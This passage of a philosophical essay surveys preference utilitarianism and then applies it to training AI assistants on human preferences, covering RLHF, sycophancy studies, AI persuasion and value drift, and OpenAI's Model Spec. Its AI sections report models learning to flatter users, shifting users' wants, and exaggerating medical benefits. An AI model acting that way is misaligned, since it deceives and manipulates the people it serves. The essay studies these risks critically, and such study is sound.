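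Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that we should compare the father's two possible lives by adding up the desires satisfied in each and subtracting those frustrated, rather than by asking which life he prefers. Suppose that, when he decides, his desire to send his sons to college has strength 10 and his desire to live has strength 8. If he dies, the total is 10 − 8 = +2. If he lives, he will be sorry about the college, but over the next thirty years he will satisfy desires with a total strength of 200 and frustrate others totaling 60, which gives +140. Living is therefore much better for him, but he chooses to die anyway. He may know about those future desires without being motivated by them now, just as someone can skip the dentist while knowing that he will regret it.

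The reply works, but it implies that some apparent sacrifices aren't real. In another of Heathwood's examples, Emma spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen instead of going to a disco with her friends. All evening she would rather be at the soup kitchen, and her choice makes no difference to the rest of her life. Heathwood concludes that she has sacrificed nothing, and that anyone who objects that the disco would have been more fun is assuming hedonism. But Emma could agree that fun isn't all that matters and still think she gave up her evening for other people.

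Heathwood's solution also brings back the problem of the addict, because it requires adding up separate desires. Parfit's global preferences handle the addict better, but the father's preference is also global, since he compared two whole lives and chose the shorter one. Someone who counts only global preferences can therefore say that he sacrificed himself only by leaving out whatever part of his preference is about his sons.

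Overvold proposed to do this by counting only preferences for things that couldn't happen at a given time unless the person existed at that time. This excludes the father's wish for his sons to be at college after his death. David Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, objects that the restriction still counts my preference to keep a promise, since I can't keep it unless I exist, even though keeping it may be a sacrifice. Heathwood objects that the restriction also excludes a fan's wish for her team to win, although the night it wins seems to be a good one for her.

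### Wanting to be badly off

Someone may also want to be badly off for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a man wants this because he feels guilty about past crimes, so he takes a hard, boring and pointless job that makes him miserable. If getting what we want is good for us, his success seems to make him better off.

Heathwood accepts this, but says it can't make him better off overall. If the job frustrates desires with a total strength of 6 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 4, his total is −6 + 4 = −2. He is badly off, as he wanted, though less so than he would be without the wish.

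If the wish has a strength of 10, we get a paradox. If it is satisfied, his total is −6 + 10 = +4, so he isn't badly off and the wish isn't satisfied after all. If it is frustrated, his total is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the wish is satisfied.

Heathwood replies that this problem also arises outside desire theories of well-being. Supposing that a man's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied also leads to a contradiction, whatever well-being is. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire.

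Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, finds it harder to deny that people can want to be badly off. He imagines a self-loathing person in a bar who fully understands what well-being is and wants less of it. In a case with two people, Ann's only desire is that Bob be well off, and Bob's only desire is that Ann be badly off. If Bob is well off, his desire is satisfied, so Ann is badly off. But then her desire is frustrated, so Bob isn't well off. It would be very strange if two people couldn't have these desires at the same time.

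Skow's solution lets satisfaction come in degrees. Suppose the guilty man's wish is fully satisfied if his well-being is −10, fully frustrated if it is +10, and partly satisfied or frustrated in between. His well-being is then −3, which makes him somewhat badly off and satisfies his wish to degree 0.3. The wish contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3, which added to −6 gives −3.

This removes the contradiction, but a preference utilitarian can avoid it more simply by not equating well-being with getting what one wants. A hedonist can say without contradiction that the guilty man wants to be miserable and is miserable. We can then ask whether this desire gives anyone else a reason to help him be miserable.

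### Respecting a choice and benefiting the chooser

Sobel thinks promoting people's well-being seems the obvious way to take them into account because we assume it coincides with what matters to them. But the two often differ. Someone may care more about preserving 10,000 acres of rain forest than about a big career advance, even though the advance would do more for her well-being.

Sobel compares ignoring such concerns to a waiter's trick. You order a salad. The waiter asks what you would want if you set health aside, and you say ice cream. He brings you ice cream and says he is only giving you what you said you wanted. Sobel thinks we do something similar if we count only the preferences that bear on a person's own well-being when she wants us to count the others.

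He proposes an "autonomy principle", which lets informed people decide which of their concerns should count, but not how much weight they get compared with other people. The principle is still consequentialist because it tells us to promote whatever concerns people put forward, whereas a liberal might say only that we should leave people alone.

Sobel reports Amartya Sen's objection that an idealist's readiness to sacrifice everything for a cause doesn't make it all right for others to ignore his well-being. Sobel grants that the objection is powerful and suggests that people's basic needs should always count, whatever preferences they put forward. That is sensible, but it means that some things matter for a person's sake even if she doesn't ask for them.

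The principle that people should get what they prefer has been defended in two ways. Harsanyi defended it as an account of what is good or bad for someone, so he needed preference satisfaction to benefit people. Hare argued from what people prescribe, which needn't be good for them. The difference rarely matters, because people mostly want things that are good for them. But we have to choose between the two approaches when a man feels so guilty that he stays in a dismal job and would prefer a worse one. Respect for his choice is a good reason not to drag him out of the job, but a poor reason to find him a worse one. If satisfying his preference matters in itself, we have a reason to do that too.

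### Hare's fanatic and the sadist

Respect for choices does not help when someone chooses to hurt other people. In his essay in Sen and Williams's volume, Hare considers a Nazi who wants to live in a society without Jews. Hare treats ideals as a kind of desire and weighs them by their strength, regardless of who holds them. He therefore accepts that we ought to satisfy the Nazi's desire if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that would cause.

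He answers that nobody has desires that intense, and certainly no actual Nazi did. He says much the same about a sadist who wants to torture someone. The victim's suffering will normally outweigh the sadist's pleasure, we can often give the sadist a substitute or even cure him, and letting him have his way would have enormous side effects.

Critics reply that torture would be wrong even if the calculation favoured it. Hare thinks this reply confuses two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people need fairly simple principles that they can apply under stress and can't break without great repugnance. In critical thinking, someone with plenty of time and all the facts works out what is best in a particular case. If one of Hare's all-knowing archangels had to bring up ordinary children, he would teach them the principles whose general acceptance has the best results. In choosing those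 principles, he would weight each case by how likely it is to occur. He wouldn't teach the children to calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and the information and would deceive themselves in their own favour.

Our horror at torture is then what we should expect from a good upbringing, and doesn't show that torture would be wrong in an unrealistic case that our principles weren't designed for. This clever reply explains why a utilitarian can be sincerely indignant about cruelty, but it also gives someone who has learned to think critically a reason to distrust that indignation whenever she is confident about the numbers.

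### Many mild dislikes

Hare's answer about intensity doesn't help when the hostile preferences are weak but numerous. Suppose a man belongs to an unpopular religion in a town of 20,000 people. He wants to stay in his home, with a strength of 500, and ten friends want him to stay, with a strength of 5 each. On the other side, 12,000 residents would slightly prefer him to leave, with a strength of only 0.1 each:

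- For making him leave: 12,000 × 0.1 = 1,200
- For letting him stay: 500 + 10 × 5 = 550

He loses even though his preference is five thousand times as strong as any of his opponents'. We can't dismiss the case as unrealistic, because mild prejudice is common and no one in this town is a fanatic.

Hare could still say that a principle of tolerance has the best results. Harsanyi, who thought we should choose general rules by their effects on everyone, could add that people need to be able to rely on their rights. If everyone knew that the town could expel anyone it disliked, all 20,000 residents might feel slightly less secure. At a strength of 0.1 each, this would add 2,000 to the man's side, more than enough to protect him.

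But most residents may know that they will never be unpopular in this way. If only the 300 other members of the man's religion have anything to fear, and each minds with a strength of 1, the total on his side rises from 550 to 850 and he still loses. Tolerance may well be the best policy in practice, because governments that expel people are rarely so careful about whom they choose. Even so, it seems wrong that the man's claim to stay in his home depends on whether his neighbours can imagine being in his position.

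### Leaving hostile preferences out

Harsanyi argued that some preferences should not count even if they survive full information and careful thought, including those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill and sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will. Harsanyi held that the malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

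Excluding malicious preferences is attractive, but it doesn't follow from preference satisfaction. Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy gives no reason to leave out a malicious preference, which may be the person's strongest. The exclusion also affects the argument from unanimity. If Bob hopes out of spite that a dead rival's favourite tree will fall, and nobody else cares, the Pareto principle implies that it is better if the tree falls. To avoid this, Harsanyi has to remove malicious preferences before applying the principle.

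Impartiality also does not require excluding malicious preferences, since we treat everyone alike whether we ignore all malice or count all of it. Robert Goodin, whom Sobel discusses, argues for excluding them because publicly endorsing mean motives offends people's dignity and self-respect. He may be right, but his argument relies on dignity rather than impartiality.

It is also hard to decide which preferences to exclude. A badly paid worker who wants her boss to lose his bonus may be envious, or may think the bonus is unfair. In the town, half of the 12,000 may wish the man ill, while the rest bear him no malice but feel more comfortable among people like themselves. Harsanyi admitted that utilitarians still needed a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

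In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He would count personal preferences, about what someone gets for himself, but not external preferences, about what goods and opportunities other people get. He thought utilitarianism appeals to us because it seems to treat people as equals, but if we count external preferences, what a person gets depends partly on how much others respect or like him. According to Sobel, Harsanyi later adopted a very similar position in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), excluding kind external preferences as well as hostile ones.

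These exclusions have different effects in the town:

| Preferences that count | For making him leave | For letting him stay |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 550 |
| All except malicious ones | 600 | 550 |
| Personal ones, including a wish for similar neighbours | 600 | 500 |
| Personal ones, not including that wish | 0 | 500 |

If a man's neighbours want him to leave because they prefer to live among people like themselves, excluding malicious preferences isn't enough to protect him. Excluding external preferences, which are preferences about what other people do or have, removes his friends' support. It protects him only if the wish for similar neighbours is treated as a disguised external preference about where he may live. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often mixed together, and that no ordinary vote could separate them. He thought this was why people need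 rights that a majority can't override.

Dworkin's argument from equality requires more than the swapping test, because a utilitarian can reply that counting a bigot's wish doesn't mean agreeing with it, and that the bigot's strength of feeling gets the same weight as anyone else's. Dworkin therefore also needs the premise that treating people as equals means not letting others' contempt for them reduce what they get.

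### Counting some people twice

Dworkin also thought that altruistic external preferences lead to double counting. Suppose 40 people want a swimming pool and 50 want a theatre, all equally strongly. Another 20 don't swim or go to the theatre, but like the swimmers and want them to have their pool. The pool wins by 60 to 50, so the swimmers' preferences seem to have been given extra weight because other people like them.

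H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice. Each of the 20 has one preference, which we count once, and leaving it out would ignore that person. This is hard to dispute if all preferences matter. The objection is stronger if benefit is what matters, because the 20 may get nothing from the pool. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Yew-Kwang Ng makes the answer depend on benefit. If I am happier because you are happy, my happiness should count too, but if I merely want you to be happy and feel no different when you are, counting my preference counts your happiness again.

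Counting moral preferences can also penalise the people who have them. In an example that Sobel takes from Allan Gibbard, Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if it would otherwise go to waste, but she wants an even split because that is fair. If we split the difference between their preferences, Iago gets three-quarters and Desdemona a quarter.

If Desdemona thinks this is the right way to divide things, she will now want only a quarter. Splitting the difference again gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on until Iago has almost the whole cake. Sobel says she misunderstood the question. She told us how she would divide the cake, and we treated her answer as her claim to a share. His autonomy principle would let her claim the whole cake and leave fairness to the procedure.

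That solution works well for Desdemona, but the same principle allows the malicious residents to put all their weight behind making the man leave. If we protect both Desdemona and the man by ignoring everyone's external preferences, we also ignore the father's wish for his sons to go to college, which mattered more to him than his life.

### When rights conflict with what everyone prefers

It would be simpler to say that the man has a right to stay in his home, whatever his neighbours feel about him. This gives the right answer however many neighbours there are. We would still have to decide which preferences a right overrides, since the neighbours may fairly object if he plays the drums at three in the morning.

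Such rights are hard to fit into any theory based on preferences. In 1970, Sen showed that they can conflict even with the Pareto principle. In a full version of the Mr A and Ms B example, there is one copy of the book. Mr A most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B read it. Ms B most wants Mr A to read it, and would rather read it herself than have nobody read it.

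If each of them has a right to decide what they read, Ms B reading it is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Mr A reading it. So it is better for Ms B to read it than Mr A. But both of them would rather Mr A read it than Ms B, so the Pareto principle gives the opposite result.

We can escape the conflict by ignoring what each of them wants the other to read. The economist James Mirrlees, writing in Sen and Williams's volume, would ignore some effects of Ms B's reading on Mr A when Mr A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about it. Peter Hammond goes further in the same volume and revises people's utilities to take account of rights. As Sen and Williams note, he admits that the revised utilities "may bear little relation to individual preferences".

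## Learning people's preferences for AI systems

Companies that build chatbots collect people's preferences on a large scale. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict how a text continues. This makes it good at producing documents but not very useful as an assistant, so developers train it further on what people prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

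1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which connects scores with choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers,

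chance that someone picks A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

where *e* is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and if A scores 5 higher, it is over 99%. Developers look for the scores that make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

The formula assumes that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference matters more to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this assumption under its usual name, Boltzmann rationality. The formula therefore measures the strength of a preference by how consistently people act on it, whereas Harsanyi measured it by the risks they would take. The two measures can give different results. Broome would presumably choose a salary of £120,000 over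 £119,950 every time, so the formula would treat this as a very strong preference, although he hardly cares about the £50.

### What the comparisons leave out

Suppose 60 people mildly prefer answer A to answer B, with a strength of +1 each, and 40 people strongly prefer B, with a strength of −5 each. If everyone consistently picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 comparisons out of 100, and the results show how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly. The reward model then scores A higher than B by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. But the sum of the preferences is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140, so a preference utilitarian would choose B.

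If people made mistakes as often as the formula predicts, B would win, because only about 44 of the 60 would pick A and almost none of the 40 would. Mistakes help here only because people with mild preferences make many of them. Mistakes can't be used to distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one, because someone with a preference strength of −5 already picks A less than 1% of the time.

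Comparisons also don't record people's reasons, or whether they were expressing a personal taste or a view about what would be good for everyone.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave, to find out what people would say if they could explain themselves. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other requests each came from fewer than a quarter of people. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction they couldn't express by choosing between two answers.

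The answers were short, about 40 words on average, and two people who independently classified a sample of them agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. But the disagreement about truthfulness is a problem for anyone trying to fit a single reward model to everybody.

### Rewarding flattery

If people prefer an answer for a bad reason, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. Flattery is the best-known example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments that compared a flattering version of an AI with one that didn't flatter. One experiment used hypothetical situations, and in the other people talked to a live system. In both, participants rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher on average.

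The researchers also found that flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair their conflicts. Someone who wants good advice about a quarrel, and mistakes agreement for good advice, is like Ahmed, who left home at 6:00 because he was wrong about the journey. We can correct both of them by appealing to their own aims. But some people may just want to hear that they were right. Their preference doesn't depend on mistaking the answer for good advice, so a preference utilitarian who objects to satisfying it has to point to something else they want, or to the other person in the quarrel.

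The experiments measured ratings but not the effects of training models on them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier research showing that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. They don't think hiring professional raters solves the problem, because raters who lack expertise tend to judge answers by fluency, confidence and length.

### Changing what users want

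A system can also get better ratings by changing its users. There is good evidence that language models can at least change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

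The second result is welcome if the AI gave people good evidence, so the ability to change minds isn't a fault in itself. Both experiments concern opinions about public questions, so they don't directly show that AI systems change what people want for their own lives.

Tomašev and colleagues study a less obvious risk using a mathematical model. An assistant that learns your values slowly, and acts on what it has learned, may keep pulling you back towards the person you used to be. Leaving out social influence and random change, their model has two rules:

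- Each month, the assistant's estimate of your values moves a fraction λ of the way towards your actual values.
- Each month, your values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that suit your circumstances.

Suppose the values that suit your circumstances move by 1 unit a month, and *w* is 1/2. Without an assistant, you end up 2 units behind, because at that distance you learn 1 unit a month, which is just enough to keep pace. An assistant with λ and α both equal to 1/4 ends up 4 units behind you and pulls you back by 1 unit a month. You then have to learn 2 units a month to advance by 1, so you end up 4 units behind your circumstances, twice as far as before. If the assistant learned faster, with λ equal to 1/2, you would be only 3 units behind.

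In the full model, people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their values, so they may keep trusting it while both fall behind. This resembles an adaptive preference, except that people adapt to a record of their own past.

The example depends on invented numbers, and nobody knows how strongly real assistants influence people's values. The model also assumes that some values suit a person's circumstances better than others, whatever the person thinks. A preference utilitarian who considered only what users currently want might find nothing wrong.

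### Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

Some AI systems learn people's preferences from what they do instead of asking them to compare answers, but the same behavior can fit several explanations. Suppose a system watches Joe take the cake whenever it is at the front of the counter. He might like whatever is in front, he might like fruit best but get distracted, or he might even hate cake and always choose what he likes least.

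Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations of people's behaviour isn't enough to identify their preferences. The absurd explanation that people systematically frustrate their own preferences can fit the same behaviour as the sensible one and be about as simple. More observations of the same kind don't help either.

To infer what Joe wants, the system needs assumptions about the mistakes he is likely to make. Programmers could give it a list of known biases, but they might leave out important ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour treating many errors as the result of limited time and mental effort. That would work well for the customers who overpay because electricity tariffs are complicated, but less well for Joe if, as Infante and colleagues suggest, he has no settled preference for the system to find.

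### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think better data would be enough. They argue that, except in narrow tasks, developers should stop trying to match preferences and instead train AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles.

They accept that a single score is often good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, since people are usually willing to trade cost against quality. But a score learned in one setting may mean little in another. Raters typically judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A vegetarian can judge which of two steak recipes is better without wanting either, and we learn very little from her judgment about what would be good for her.

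An assistant that helps someone for years also has to handle changes in what they want. If the change comes from learning, the assistant could aim at the person's informed preferences. But Paul the artist and Paul the banker may both be well informed, so information alone doesn't determine which of them the assistant should serve. If it always serves whatever he currently wants, it may have an incentive to make him want things that are easier to provide. To rule this out, developers would need a test for manipulation, and every such test has difficult cases.

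Finally, people may want things that nobody should help them get. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards.

This proposal explains many ordinary judgments. A student may want a tutor to write her essay, but a good tutor won't, and we can say so without working out what the student would want if she were fully informed. It is less clear what makes a standard the right one. If a standard is right because people would agree to it, we need to know whether they agree as bargainers, who can use their power to get better terms, or as Scanlon's contractors, who may reject a standard only if it is reasonable to do so. Kazeev and Phan add that people with bad values could negotiate a bad standard.

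Developers have asked the public about standards on a small scale. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's existing guidelines, and the company made some changes where they didn't. This is closer to the proposal than asking people which of two answers they like, but the respondents didn't negotiate the standards and had no power to reject the result.

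A preference utilitarian can also accept much of the proposal. If AI systems that follow role-specific standards satisfy people's preferences better than systems that try to satisfy them directly, developers could train systems on those standards for the same reason that Hare's archangels would teach children simple principles. The argument therefore counts against using preferences as a training target, but it doesn't settle whether preferences are what ultimately matters.

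### Values, preference change and aspirations

Other critics agree that matching preferences is the wrong aim but disagree about what should replace it. If a man watches short videos until two every morning, a system that learns from his behaviour will infer that he wants more of them.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that the man's behaviour mixes values with habits, social pressure and addiction. They want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent why people care about things and how their values support one another. Such a system might learn that the man started watching because he wanted to keep up with his friends, and help him keep up with them instead.

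Edelman and colleagues don't think it is enough to count only a person's informed preferences, because someone has to decide what "full information" includes, and preferences can't settle this. But deciding that friendship is a value and scrolling is an addiction also requires a judgment that doesn't come from the person's preferences. They accept this and want to make such judgments openly, drawing on philosophical accounts of how people come to endorse new values. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

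In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) focus more on how the man came to want the videos. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. He may want another video, plan to sleep, think of himself as an attentive father and value his family, all at the same time. Since AI systems affect every layer, Kanwal and Tran think developers should govern how people's preferences change, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and the changes don't come from manipulation.

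This addresses the problem of the secretary who persuades John not to mind waiting, which a system that only satisfies current preferences can't recognise. But it requires someone to decide which changes to allow. John endorsed the effects of the gas in the waiting room, so his endorsement alone can't show that a change should be allowed.

Kazeev and Phan think that even coherent, well-considered preferences can lead a society into dysfunction. They want developers to make competence the objective, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People could still adjust a system's language and style, and choose among many values that respect these limits. Kazeev and Phan would judge an assistant's advice to the man by whether it helped him reach his goals, such as sleeping more, not by how highly he rated it.

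Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging advice by its results. A system might learn that patients take their medicine more reliably if it exaggerates the benefits. They call flattery and this kind of paternalism mirror images, since one deceives people to win their approval and the other deceives them for their own good. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, not as one consideration to weigh against others. This seems right, and a reward based only on outcomes wouldn't guarantee honesty.

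But preferences still matter in two places. Competence requires a goal, and Kazeev and Phan let the user supply it. They also defend their limits partly by saying that people, on reflection, aspire to have accurate and honest AI. If that is the reason for the limits, it is an appeal to informed preferences. Their other argument is that honesty and predictable rules help societies flourish, but this requires an account of flourishing that someone who prefers a different kind of society would accept.

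### The case for staying with preferences

Many of these criticisms show only that developers measure preferences badly. Developers could ask people how much they care, let them give reasons, and ask again a month later whether the advice helped. They could also ask what kind of assistant people want, as well as which answer they like. The 49% who asked for truthfulness were stating a preference, so we can object to flattery because it frustrates what many people want from an AI system.

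The alternatives also give more power to whoever writes the standards. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. They criticise this practice. They also report that researchers are increasingly replacing human raters with synthetic data and AI judges. If a company writes the standards and uses its own models to apply them, users may have less influence than they had when they compared answers.

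Training on preferences has worked reasonably well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise the method but accept that it has led models to give answers that users prefer and has reduced harmful answers.

These are good reasons to keep asking people what they want, but they don't show that satisfying preferences is what makes a system's behaviour good. Someone who believes in thick values or role-specific standards could also consult preferences as evidence and as a check on the developer. The case is weakest when a system has changed what people want. The placid students in the waiting room, for example, have lost their impatience, and asking them better questions about waiting won't bring it back.

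### OpenAI's Model Spec

In its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI tries to take account of both what people ask for and what they care about. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a revision, explains that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. The revised guidance starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

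OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, but it doesn't give users the final say on everything. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. This is very different from preference utilitarianism, because even a very strong preference doesn't entitle a user to something that OpenAI's firm boundaries exclude.

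Within these limits, the model should use information about people to interpret their instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take this into account, but should state the assumption so the person can correct it. It should be more careful about guessing what people want to hear. For example, if a user once described himself as a committed Democrat, the model shouldn't treat that as a request for slanted news about the Supreme Court.

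The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails people when something unexpected comes up. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it and help him think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide on reflection as a decision he has already made.

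The Spec gives informed preferences a more limited role than Harsanyi's theory does. A prediction about what a user would want if better informed gives the model a reason to speak up, but the user still decides. The Spec can therefore leave open whether the user's instruction or his considered view is the better guide to what is good for him. This restraint is sensible because the model may be wrong about him, and people often care about making their own decisions even when they make them badly.

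Respecting someone's decision is harder when he has made two that conflict. Suppose a user tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. As thezvi explains the rule, the model should remind him of his earlier instruction, but order the cake if he says he still wants it. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The user might agree when he gives the instruction, but be annoyed later if the model won't order the cake.
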